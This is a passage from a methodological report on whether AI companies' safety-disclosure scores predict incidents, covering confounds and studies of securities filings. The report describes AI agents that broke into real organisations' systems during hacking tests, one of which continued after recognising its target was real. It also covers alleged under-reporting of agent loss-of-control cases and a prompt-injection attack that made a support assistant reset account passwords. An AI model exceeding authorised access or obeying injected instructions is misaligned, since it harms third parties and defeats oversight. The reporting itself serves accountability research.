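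Collecting more incidents can't make up for having too few companies. To detect a harm rate 20 percent lower in one group of companies than in another, with Poisson counts and equal exposure, a study needs about 315 recorded incidents in each group. The AI Incident Database, with nearly 1,800 entries, might yield that many, though almost half of the entries have no known developer. But if companies also differ from each other by as much as α = 0.5 implies, the study would need about 158 companies in each group even if every company had thousands of incidents, because those differences don't shrink as the counts grow. An effect of 20 percent is already optimistic, since thirty working measures separated a full score from an empty one by only about 18 points in the made-up example at the start.

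Following the same companies for several years lets each serve as its own comparison. Four years of data on eight companies give 32 observations, but these are not independent if little changes from year to year. If the scores stay the same and incident rates correlate at 0.8 between years, the 32 observations carry about as much information as 9 independent ones (32 / (1 + 3 × 0.8)). Software that treats all 32 as independent will report standard errors that are too small. A safer check is to shuffle the scores among the companies, keeping each company's years together, and count how often a random assignment produces a link at least as strong as the real one. Eight companies allow 40,320 assignments, enough for a test, and the method needs no assumption about how incidents vary. But shuffling can't make up for scores that rarely change. If only two companies changed their documents during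 the four years, the estimate of β in a model with company effects depends on those two.

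## Why the correlation can mislead

Adding companies or years to a study makes its estimate more precise but doesn't remove confounds, which are factors that influence both the coverage score and the recorded incidents. If famous companies write longer documents and attract more reporters, scores and recorded incidents will rise together in a study of any size. Below, a confound's push is positive if it makes high-scoring companies appear to have more incidents and negative if it makes them appear to have fewer.

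### Open companies also admit more

A company that publishes a lot about its safeguards may also be more willing to publish its failures. This openness would bias the correlation between disclosure and incidents upward, because a regression on recorded incidents can't separate it from greater danger.

In the summer of 2026 several developers had to decide how open to be about the same kind of failure. While they were testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), the agents got into the systems of real organisations. Many of the cases happened because a security company called Irregular ran tests for several laboratories on machines that were connected to the internet by mistake. Although these cases had the same cause, they became public in different ways.

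Anthropic itself disclosed three breaches on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and news coverage such as PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) followed. Staff had found the breaches, the earliest from April, by reviewing 141,006 test runs. They began the review because OpenAI had disclosed a breach two days before. The two victims they managed to reach had noticed nothing, so the public might never have heard of these cases if Anthropic had not disclosed them. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case involving an Anthropic model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Anthropic revealed a fourth case of its own (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity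 Incident*, 2026).

OpenAI's record of disclosing incidents is mixed. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it. In early August OpenAI announced another breach, of an unnamed institution's website. But according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, it acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders had made them public. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Reuters reported another, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident.

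Meta and Google confirmed their cases after press reports. The Information, a technology news site, reported Meta's on 5 August, and Meta confirmed it the same day (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google's three breaches happened in May. Irregular says it told the laboratories concerned in late July, and Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said the hacks had done no harm and so did not warrant disclosure (Anews, *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test*, 2026).

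On 31 August, a researcher would have counted at least three of these breaches for Anthropic and none for Google. SaferAI had scored Anthropic's safety framework well above Google DeepMind's, so the count would have linked the higher score to more breaches. Three weeks later, most of the difference in breach counts had gone, though no company had become safer or more dangerous.

Four companies are too few to show whether companies that are open about their safety measures are also open about their failures. OpenAI scored highest in the White House assessment but did not disclose the wiki episode. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but admitted more than 80 to investigators. No court has tested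 the claim, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. If the figures are right, about a third of the cases were public.

A researcher can check for this confound by counting only incidents made public by victims, courts, outside testers or reporters rather than by the companies themselves. If high-scoring companies have more incidents overall but not in this smaller set, openness explains the excess. Researchers can also compare how long companies take to disclose a failure after learning of it, which was six days for Anthropic's three cases and about seven weeks for Google's.

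Outsiders still miss many incidents. California says OpenAI's total is higher than outside researchers had found on their own, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Official records don't yet make up for this. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but the authorities have no duty to publish the reports, and that California's law for the largest developers doesn't require public disclosure either. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that the American government typically learns about AI failures from the media.

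### Incidents lead companies to write more

Companies also change their documents because something has gone wrong. OpenAI listed new controls in the same post in which it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic set out a month's worth of changes on 31 August. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains disclosure rules and six reports of unexpected behaviour. Critics had accused it of disclosing incidents too slowly, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The same happens with consumer products. In September 2025, California's attorney general praised steps that OpenAI had taken after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

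If a company adds to its safety disclosures in 2026 because of failures that year, a score assigned at the end of 2026 will reflect the new text, and the 2026 incident count will include those failures. The correlation within the year is then positive because the incidents caused the disclosure.

Using the previous year's score removes the most obvious form of the problem, but a subtler error biases the result in the opposite direction. Suppose every company can expect 10 incidents a year, with only chance variation between years, and companies that have 15 or more then publish a page of new measures that have no effect. These companies averaged 16.2 incidents in the bad year and can expect 10 in the next, a fall of 38 percent. A model with company effects compares each company with itself over time, so its estimate would wrongly include this fall as an effect of the page.

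A researcher can check for both errors by testing whether a company's disclosure score tends to rise after a bad year. If it does, it is fairer to compare companies that had equally bad years, only some of which rewrote their documents. This comparison could still mislead, because the companies that rewrote their documents may have learned that their problems were lasting, while the others may have had good reason to blame bad luck.

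The correlation can also mislead if a study uses the wrong dates for incidents. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but the breaches happened between April and July. Anthropic published its changes on 31 August, so a researcher using the monitor's date would conclude that Anthropic improved its documents one day before the incident. Companies also know about failures before the public does. If Google had added a passage on isolating its tests in August, after Irregular's warning, a researcher using the dates of press reports would have recorded the safeguard as coming before three breaches. Dating incidents by when they happened removes this error if those dates are known.

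### Size, fame and capability

A large company can pay people to write policies, and it also has more users and gets more scrutiny from critics and reporters. A researcher can include the number of users in the exposure term. Fame is harder to handle because it raises the probability that an incident is recorded, and the company effect can't account for it if a start-up becomes a household name during the study. Fame pushes the correlation between disclosures and recorded incidents in a positive direction. A partial check is to add a yearly count of news stories about the company that are unrelated to safety, such as stories about its funding.

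More capable models can lead to both more safety disclosure and more severe incidents. Safety frameworks are mostly about dangerous capabilities, so a developer of strong models has more to write about. Strong models can also do damage that weak ones can't, such as breaking into a company they weren't asked to attack.

Testing for such capabilities earns credit on several checklists, but it also creates opportunities for incidents. A developer that ran no hacking tests could not have had any of the summer's test breaches. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of its 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with the same faulty machines and only 10,000 runs would probably have had no breach. The extra incidents are a real side effect of a safety measure, so a study of whether the measure reduces total harm should not adjust for them. A researcher who wants to know whether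 users are safer should count test incidents separately.

Capability can completely hide a protective effect of disclosure. Suppose all variables are scaled to have the same spread, the coverage score has an effect of −0.3 on the incident rate, capability has an effect of 0.5, and the score and capability correlate at 0.6. The correlation between the score and the incident rate is then −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.

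Researchers can correct for this by measuring capability, for instance with benchmark results, and including it in the regression. With a perfect measure, the regression recovers the real effect of −0.3. If the measure captures only half of the variation in capability, the estimate is about −0.12, less than half the real effect. No benchmark captures capability perfectly, so the correction is likely to be incomplete.

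It is also uncertain in which direction capability biases the correlation. In Anthropic's three cases, the oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, and the newest one stopped. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. If the pattern held, stronger models would cause milder incidents, and capability would make the correlation between disclosure and severity more negative.

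### Who sees the failure

Two developers with equally unreliable models can have very different public incident records if one serves consumers and the other sells to firms. When a consumer chatbot gives dangerous advice, the person who received it may have a transcript, and a relative or lawyer who can help make the incident public. When a model sold to firms makes the same kind of error, the client may not notice, may blame its own staff, or may prefer not to tell its customers.

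The direction of the bias depends on which kind of company scores higher, and the indexes differ on that. IBM and Cohere both sell mainly to businesses, but IBM came first on the transparency index and Cohere came last in SaferAI's assessment. If few of either company's failures reach the public, IBM makes a correlation based on the transparency index more negative, and Cohere makes one based on SaferAI's scores more positive.

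The next example, with invented numbers, shows how badly this can distort a result.

| Company | Coverage score | Recorded incidents per million users |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot A | 60 | 10 |
| Consumer chatbot B | 70 | 8 |
| Business supplier C | 20 | 2 |
| Business supplier D | 30 | 1.6 |

In each pair, the company with the higher disclosure score has a fifth fewer incidents than the other. But across all four companies, the correlation between score and incidents is +0.91, so a reader would conclude that more disclosure goes with more harm.

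Researchers can check whether the correlation is misleading by comparing companies that sell the same kind of product, or by comparing companies on one kind of harm at a time, and seeing whether its sign changes. But splitting eight companies into two groups of four leaves too little data, since a correlation among four companies has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Many developers also sell the same model through an app for the public and a service for firms, and publish one set of documents for both. In those cases, researchers can sort the incidents by product but not the disclosure score.

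### Shocks that reach every company

A common shock is an event that affects all companies at about the same time, such as a new law or a burst of press interest. Incidents in the OECD's database rose by almost 50 percent between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Companies have also published more about safety over the years, including in the wave of disclosure that followed ChatGPT. If every company's disclosure score went from 30 to 40 to 50 over three years while its recorded incidents went from 10 to 15 to 22, pooling the years would give a correlation close to 1, even though all the companies had identical scores and incident counts each year.

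Year effects in a regression remove this kind of trend, as does comparing companies only within the same year, but neither fully removes a shock that reaches only some companies. Irregular's fault affected its clients, and eight publicly known breaches (three at Anthropic, three at Google, one each at Meta and OpenAI) seem to stem from it. Suppose the fault added two incidents at each of four clients and none at four other developers. A year effect would subtract roughly one incident from all eight, so the clients would still look a little too dangerous and the others a little too safe. If the clients also have higher disclosure scores because checklists reward outside testing, the remaining bias pushes the correlation between disclosure and incidents upward.

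In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) quotes Irregular's spokesperson calling the first three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Eight breaches from one fault are much weaker evidence than eight unrelated failures. A researcher can count the fault once per company, or leave it out, and see how much the result changes. It is also unclear which developers to mark as affected, because Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected its other clients.

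### Which companies are in the sample

The way index makers choose which companies to score can create a correlation between disclosure and incidents where none exists. Suppose that half of 100 companies disclose a lot and half have many incidents, and that the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 25 companies. An index maker scores only companies that are well known for their disclosures or their incidents, which leaves out the 25 with little disclosure and few incidents. Among the scored companies, 25 of the 50 that disclose a lot have many incidents, compared with all 25 of those that disclose little. The selection biases the correlation downward, making disclosure appear to halve the risk of having many incidents.

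Selection can also hide a real link. SaferAI assessed only companies that had published a safety framework, so its data leave out developers without one. If the true correlation across all developers is −0.5, and scores vary only half as much in the sample as across all developers, the correlation in the sample will be about −0.28. Studies of securities filings have a similar limit. Only listed companies have to file, so these studies leave out privately held start-ups, which may have the thinnest documents and the least public scrutiny.

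A researcher can avoid the first error by fixing the list of companies before looking at scores or incidents, for example by including every developer that released a model above a certain size. The researcher could also count incidents for the ten companies that the transparency index's makers contacted but didn't score, then run the test twice, giving all ten the lowest plausible score and then the highest. If the correlation has the same sign both times, the missing scores didn't produce that sign. This check doesn't account for small developers that are missing from incident records because nobody traced the failures back to them.

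### Writing for the score

Once buyers or regulators look at a score, companies benefit from raising it even if their safety practices don't improve, and the easiest way to raise it is to write better disclosures. As with boilerplate, this pushes the correlation towards zero. If the true correlation between practice and harm is −0.5, the correlation between scores and harm would be about −0.45 when differences in practice explain 80 percent of the variation in scores, and −0.22 when they explain only 20 percent. The correlation could even turn positive if the companies with the worst reputations work hardest on their documents, as legitimacy theory predicts.

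There is little direct evidence that AI companies write safety disclosures to score well on an index. The closest is the dispute over what OpenAI told the public. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's office says that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published a detailed report and strengthened its safeguards. But KPBS also reports that OpenAI admitted, after the Hugging Face attack, that it had not monitored its agents in ways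 its own researchers considered important. A scorer who gave OpenAI credit for promising constant oversight would have credited oversight that was at least partly missing.

None of this shows that OpenAI wrote the sentence with a scorer in mind. Lawsuits may discourage empty promises, though the size of the penalties is uncertain. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with a court order. If a court counted each of 80 cases as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, but courts may count violations differently.

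An index maker could keep some items unpublished to detect whether companies are writing disclosures to raise their scores. If scores on the published items rise by 20 points in a year and scores on similar unpublished items rise by 5, publishing the items probably caused about 15 points of the rise. Some of those 15 points may still reflect real changes, though only someone with access to the company's internal operations can tell. For example, a company that reads an item about whistleblowers may then set up a reporting channel.

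### Which of these problems have limits

Testing whether scores predict incidents can still be useful despite the many possible errors, because researchers can work out the maximum size of several of them.

Suppose that every company's public record covers between a third and all of its real incidents, with the lower limit taken from the share implied by California's figures for OpenAI. Differences in recording could then produce at most a threefold gap between companies with the same true rate. They could fully account for a recorded gap of two to one, but with a gap of five to one, the company with more recorded incidents must have a true rate at least about 1.7 times as high. These results depend on the assumed third, which comes from unproven allegations about one company and one kind of failure. Google's public record covered none of three incidents until a newspaper contacted the company.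 Mengesha and colleagues sensibly suggest giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

Epidemiologists can calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain a correlation. Suppose companies with high disclosure scores have half the incident rate of low scorers. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor would have to be about 3.4 times as common among high scorers and reduce the incident rate by a factor of about 3.4, and a factor that strong would be hard to overlook. If high scorers have only 20 percent fewer incidents, both figures drop to about 1.8, and having a larger share of business customers could plausibly have that much influence. So a study could defend a large effect against the objection that a hidden factor explains it, but would struggle to defend the smaller effect that a good disclosure score is likely to have.

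Careful dating mostly settles whether disclosures came before incidents, and year effects account for shocks that affect all companies equally. The hardest problems to limit are differences in capability and disclosures written to score well, because correcting for them requires good measurements of capability or actual practice, which nobody outside the companies has.

Most of the known biases push the correlation upward, so a negative correlation would be more informative than a positive one if the researcher had fixed the sample in advance, compared similar products and accounted for recovery from bad years. A simple correlation between this year's disclosure scores and this year's incident counts, with none of the checks below, is nearly useless.

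| Confound | Direction of the push | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about failures | Positive | Count only incidents that outsiders made public |
| Documents written after an incident | Positive within the same year | Use scores from before the incident happened |
| Documents written after an unusually bad year | Negative in before-and-after comparisons | Compare with companies that had an equally bad year and changed nothing |
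| Size and fame | Positive | Adjust for use and for unrelated press coverage |
| Capability | Probably positive for counts, unclear for severity | Adjust for test results and count test incidents separately |
| Product mix | Either, depending on the index | Compare within one type of product or harm |
| Common shocks | Positive over time | Compare within the same year and count a shared fault once |
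| Choosing companies known for documents or for trouble | Negative | Fix the list of companies first and try extreme values for missing scores |
| Leaving out companies that publish nothing | Towards zero | Score the missing companies |
| Writing for the score | Towards zero, possibly positive | Compare published items with unpublished ones |

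## What studies linking AI disclosures to incidents have found

None of the studies in this section directly tests the relationship by regressing companies' incident rates, adjusted for use, on their coverage scores. The *LLM Safety Mechanisms Explorer* includes both scores and incidents but does not link them. Researchers have mostly compared the harms that companies' documents warn about with the harms that later made the news. This is easier because it requires neither user numbers nor a score for each company. The comparison still matters for coverage scores, because a checklist of measures against the wrong harms couldn't predict incidents even if every company described its practices truthfully.

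### Matching incidents to risk warnings

The largest comparison uses companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. The safety indexes hardly use these filings. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe in them any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and misleading statements can bring lawsuits and fines. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 9,001 AI incidents to 18,229 of these filings from 328 companies to find out whether a company had warned of each kind of harm before it happened.

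The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor, as they stood in early September 2026. Language models checked the monitor's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents from a list that had held about 15,800 incidents and hazards in June. The other 2,872 came from the two human-reviewed databases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then read each record and the articles it cites, and recorded who built the system, who deployed it, whom it harmed, and which of 24 risk types the harm belonged to. The types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines the risks in 74 published frameworks.

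Opus coded the filings with the same 24 types of harm. It read every sentence that mentioned AI or an AI technique, together with the sentences on either side. Of the 7,495 such passages in the risk sections of annual and quarterly reports, only 2,367 named at least one of these types.

The kappa between Opus and a human coder was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on a sample of 100 passages. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 recoded a tenth of the incidents in three runs. Its agreement with Opus was good on the risk type (0.88 to 0.90) and weaker on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). These figures are far above the 0.31 that two people reached on severity in the MIT test, probably because it is easier to recognise a privacy breach than to judge how bad it was.

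For each incident, the researchers checked which risk types the company's filings named when the harm began, and whether its next regular report named the incident's type. A current filing that reported the incident also counted as disclosure after the event. If several listed companies were involved, one company's warning was enough. The researchers excluded 6,771 incidents that involved no company that files with the SEC, and another 329 that lacked a usable filing before or after the event. The remaining 1,901 fall into four groups.

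| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk type named before the incident** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) |
| **Risk type not named before** | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Two Google incidents from November 2024 illustrate the two large groups, covered and missed incidents. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, named that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident, so it counts as covered. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet named no such risk in either filing, so the incident counts as missed.

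An incident may count as covered even if the warning was vague. Opus and another Claude model reread 94 covered incidents beside the disclosure passages matched to them, and each judged that the passage described the harm in 89 cases. Opus rated only 46 of these matches as specific. The other 43 relied on general sentences, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as a warning that Bing's chatbot would make things up. Tesla accounts for 26 of the 46 specific matches because its filings describe crashes with its driver-assistance system switched on. Only Claude models did this check, so it wouldn't reveal a shared tendency to read vague sentences generously.

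The share of incidents that companies had not warned about also depends on how finely the researchers sort harms. It is 50 percent with 24 types of harm, 42 percent with seven broad domains, and 26 percent if a warning about any AI harm counts.

### Which harms the documents name

Companies named the risk type before or after the incident in 67 percent of system failures, which include wrong answers, unreliable behaviour and security holes. They did so in only 2 percent (4 of 169) of incidents involving social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. Companies did not name the risk type in 41 percent of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations and 78 percent of those that harmed society.

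Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm once somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose data leaks can complain to a regulator or sue, but nobody in particular has a claim when the news gets less reliable. This explanation fits the SEC's rules, which ask about risks to investors, and the wording of the filings. Of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company had named at some point, 365 match passages that mention only harm to the company, through fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation. But the researchers studied filings, not costs, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or cost something that the company left out.

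Fraud does not fit this explanation well, because 42 percent of fraud incidents were missed even though one would expect a company to worry about scams on its platform. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that in most of these incidents outsiders misused the system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, and that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

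Developers' technical documents also leave out misuse. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 461,000 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the risks that the cards mention, and sorted these risks and the 869 incidents then in the AI Incident Database into the same seven categories.

| Category | Share of risks mentioned in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
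|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Malicious use accounts for a share of the incidents more than five times its share of the developers' warnings. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers write about what they can test, such as errors on long texts, while misuse depends on what other people decide to do. Researchers paid more attention to malicious use, which made up 17 percent of the risks in an earlier edition of the MIT repository, but misinformation made up only 6 percent.

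The model-card percentages may be misleading. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risk, and 52,983 of those still held the template text that asks the developer to fill it in. Among the risk sections, 96 percent were exact copies of another. Rao and colleagues counted every copy when they compared the sources, so a warning about bias in one popular model can be counted thousands of times as developers adapt the model and keep its card. The incident shares are also distorted, because they reflect what newspapers cover. These two problems probably don't explain a gap as wide as 4 against 22 percent, but they might explain the gap on misinformation.

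The two kinds of document also underreport different risks. Model cards mostly cover bias, whereas listed companies' SEC filings missed 85 percent of the pre-2024 incidents in which discrimination or toxic content demeaned a group of people. A checklist drawn from either source would not resemble the mix of recorded harms. One based on model cards would include many measures against bias and few against fraud, and one based on SEC filings would have done the reverse until recently.

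Rao and colleagues pooled all developers and all incidents. They did not check whether each model's developer had warned of the harm the model later caused, so their comparison can't rank developers. The SEC study does link incidents to companies, but it excludes most cases of malicious use. These make up 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents but only 8 percent of the 1,901 usable ones, largely because the records of 1,706 malicious-use incidents name no developer or deployer.

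### Chance, and the rise after ChatGPT

The gap between 67 and 2 percent could arise even if companies treated the two kinds of harm alike, for example, if social harms tended to occur at companies that disclose little or in years when no company disclosed much. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, checked again which had been disclosed beforehand, and repeated this 1,000 times.

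The overall share with prior disclosure stayed at 45 percent, as it more or less had to, because the shuffle reassigns the same risk types within the same company and year. After shuffling, companies would have warned in advance of 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of social harms, a gap of 25 percentage points. The real figures were 62 and 1 percent, a gap of 61 points. So the mix of companies and years explains about two fifths of the gap, and the rest comes from which harms companies choose to name.

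The pattern is similar within companies. Among the thirteen companies that had both system failures and social harms, the share of incidents they had warned of beforehand was 52 percentage points higher for system failures. Alphabet had warned of 66 percent of its system failures and none of its social harms, Microsoft of 60 percent and none, and Meta of 61 percent and 4 percent.

The shuffle says nothing about whether disclosure predicts the number of incidents, since each company keeps exactly the incidents it had.

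Most companies that began to warn about AI did so at about the same time. At the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 13 percent of the companies in the study named at least one AI harm in the filings then in force. That share rose to 46 percent two years later and 57 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company first named a particular type of risk. Of these, 94 percent fell in 2023 or later, and more than a quarter fell in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after the release. Warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons spread from one company to 45 percent of companies in less than four years.

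This makes a shared shock a better explanation than companies learning from their own mistakes. Only 6 percent of the 972 occasions followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because most of these companies have few incidents. Starting from the incidents gives a better test. When a company had not named a risk type before an incident of that type, it did so afterwards in 9 percent of cases, and nearly two thirds of those incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding AI warnings anyway. These filings give little support to legitimacy theory, which holds that companies write more after they are criticized. The theory may still hold for the safety policies that AI laboratories rewrote after the breaches of 2026.

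The number of incidents with a disclosed risk type rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 a quarter in the first half of 2026. Year effects would remove a common rise like this from a regression of incidents on disclosure, but they would also remove most of the variation in disclosure, making any relationship between the two hard to estimate.

### When the harm began

Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap between the start of a harm and its listing in a database was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485. Publicly traded companies file reports every quarter, so a company will usually file at least one during a four-month gap, and that report could be mistaken for a warning issued before the harm.

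The researchers measured this error using the 1,036 of 1,901 incidents that they had dated by the start of the harm. Switching to the recorded date changed 106 of these, about one in ten, from not disclosed beforehand to disclosed. The other 865 incidents had only a recorded date, so some of the same error probably remains. If it affects a tenth of those too, the true share with prior disclosure is nearer 40 percent than 45. The gap between system failures and social harms is almost the same with either date.

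### Why matching doesn't show who is safer

The SEC study measures the share of past incidents that the company had warned about. It doesn't measure how many incidents to expect from a company that discloses a lot, which is what a user of a coverage score wants to know. A company that discloses a lot can have warned about most of its incidents and still have more of them than a company that discloses little.

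Suppose companies E and F have the same number of users, but E's filings warn about 20 of the 24 risk types and F's warn about 5. E has 100 incidents, 90 of them of types it had warned about. F has 10 incidents, 3 of them of types it had warned about. E's match rate is 90 percent and F's is 30 percent, even though F's users experience a tenth as many incidents.

Tesla had warned in advance of the type of incident involved in 93 percent of its cases, by far the highest share among the big companies, because it had long told investors that its cars might crash with driver assistance switched on. This shows that Tesla understood the risk, but not that its cars crash less often than others. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, which could reflect carelessness or simply that AI failures are small compared with the rest of their business.

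The second difficulty is that a company can warn of a risk without protecting against it. Meta told investors in January 2026 that its AI tools exposed it to "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" (prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads). In April, hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting Instagram passwords and took over accounts, including some belonging to well-known people and brands. This counts as a covered incident because Meta had warned of this type of attack, but the warning didn't prevent it. A coverage score would instead be based on the defences Meta had described, which Allmendinger and colleagues didn't collect.

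Annual reports in the UK suggest that listed companies rarely go beyond warning that AI is a risk. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. The study counted a mention as substantive only if it explained how the risk would arise and gave specific controls, named systems or measurable targets. In 2025, 643 reports mentioned AI risk, but only 67, or 4.3 percent of all that year's reports, did so substantively. Most of the rest only named an area of risk, such as regulation.

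An index built on these reports could therefore credit two companies in five or one in 23, depending on whether it rewards mentioning AI risk or describing a safeguard. Company size would matter under either rule. Among reports from the 100 largest listed companies, 68.6 percent mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4 percent on AIM, the London exchange's market for smaller firms. Jaworski and Sutton stress that disclosing AI risk is not the same as being exposed to it. A company that describes its AI risk in detail may be well governed, or it may only have better lawyers and investors who ask more questions.

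Their classifier is reasonably good at spotting mentions of AI risk. On 474 passages, it found 97 percent of the real mentions, and 82 percent of what it flagged was correct. These figures may be slightly too high, because one person labelled the passages and then rechecked only those where the classifier disagreed, so the annotator's other mistakes were less likely to be caught. Rating how concrete a passage is requires finer judgement, and the researchers treat that rating as approximate.

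An older study shows the trouble with looking only at incidents. Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Data Transparency*, took 135 incidents from the AI Incident Database in March 2024, choosing those whose reports mentioned data. The incidents involved 54 distinct AI systems. For 29 of these, including most of the self-driving and facial-recognition products, the researchers couldn't identify the underlying model. They scored the other 25 on ten indicators of training-data openness from the first edition of the transparency index. The average score was 2 out of 10, and nine models scored zero.

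The ten well-known models in the index, which its makers chose without regard to incidents, also averaged 20 percent on those indicators, so the result isn't evidence that secretive systems cause incidents. The ten aren't a proper comparison group either, because some of them, such as GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion 2, appear in both samples. To link secrecy to harm, a study would need systems with few or no incidents as well as systems with many. Worth and colleagues didn't set out to test that link, and they lacked the resources to ask companies about missing information, a step that later raised scores on the index by almost 10 points on average.

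The SEC study also excludes companies without SEC filings, including TikTok, Anthropic, X and OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. It therefore has no data on Anthropic, which came first in the SaferAI and Future of Life Institute assessments described earlier, or on OpenAI, which came first in the White House scoring. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 percent of the usable incidents that remain. Allmendinger and colleagues released their data, but a researcher adding coverage scores to it would be missing the developers whose scores people most want to check.

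### Whether companies report the failure itself

Securities filings also offer a partial check on whether companies that disclose more are more open about their failures, because the filings contain both general warnings and any admissions that something went wrong.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) used a method they had fixed in advance to check how companies' filings mentioned AI incidents after they happened. They took the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026 and kept the 307 that involved American listed companies, of which there were 21. For each incident, they read the company's filings over the next 12 months and recorded the strongest mention they found.

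| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A legal consequence of it, such as a case or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language on the same technology and the same harm | 84 | 27.4% |
| General AI-risk language with a weaker connection | 194 | 63.2% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies used some general language about AI risk after 91 percent of the incidents but identified the incident itself after about 1 percent. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar rate in a larger sample, where companies themselves reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7 percent). After 88 percent of the incidents covered by general language, the company left the passage unchanged or made edits that added nothing about the risk.

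The few incidents that companies disclosed in substance mostly involved money or legal matters. Zillow, the property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi business. Severity alone had no detectable influence on disclosure. Companies disclosed in substance two of the 42 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla classed as severe (4.8 percent), compared with five of the other 265 (1.9 percent). With only seven cases in total, the difference could easily be due to chance.

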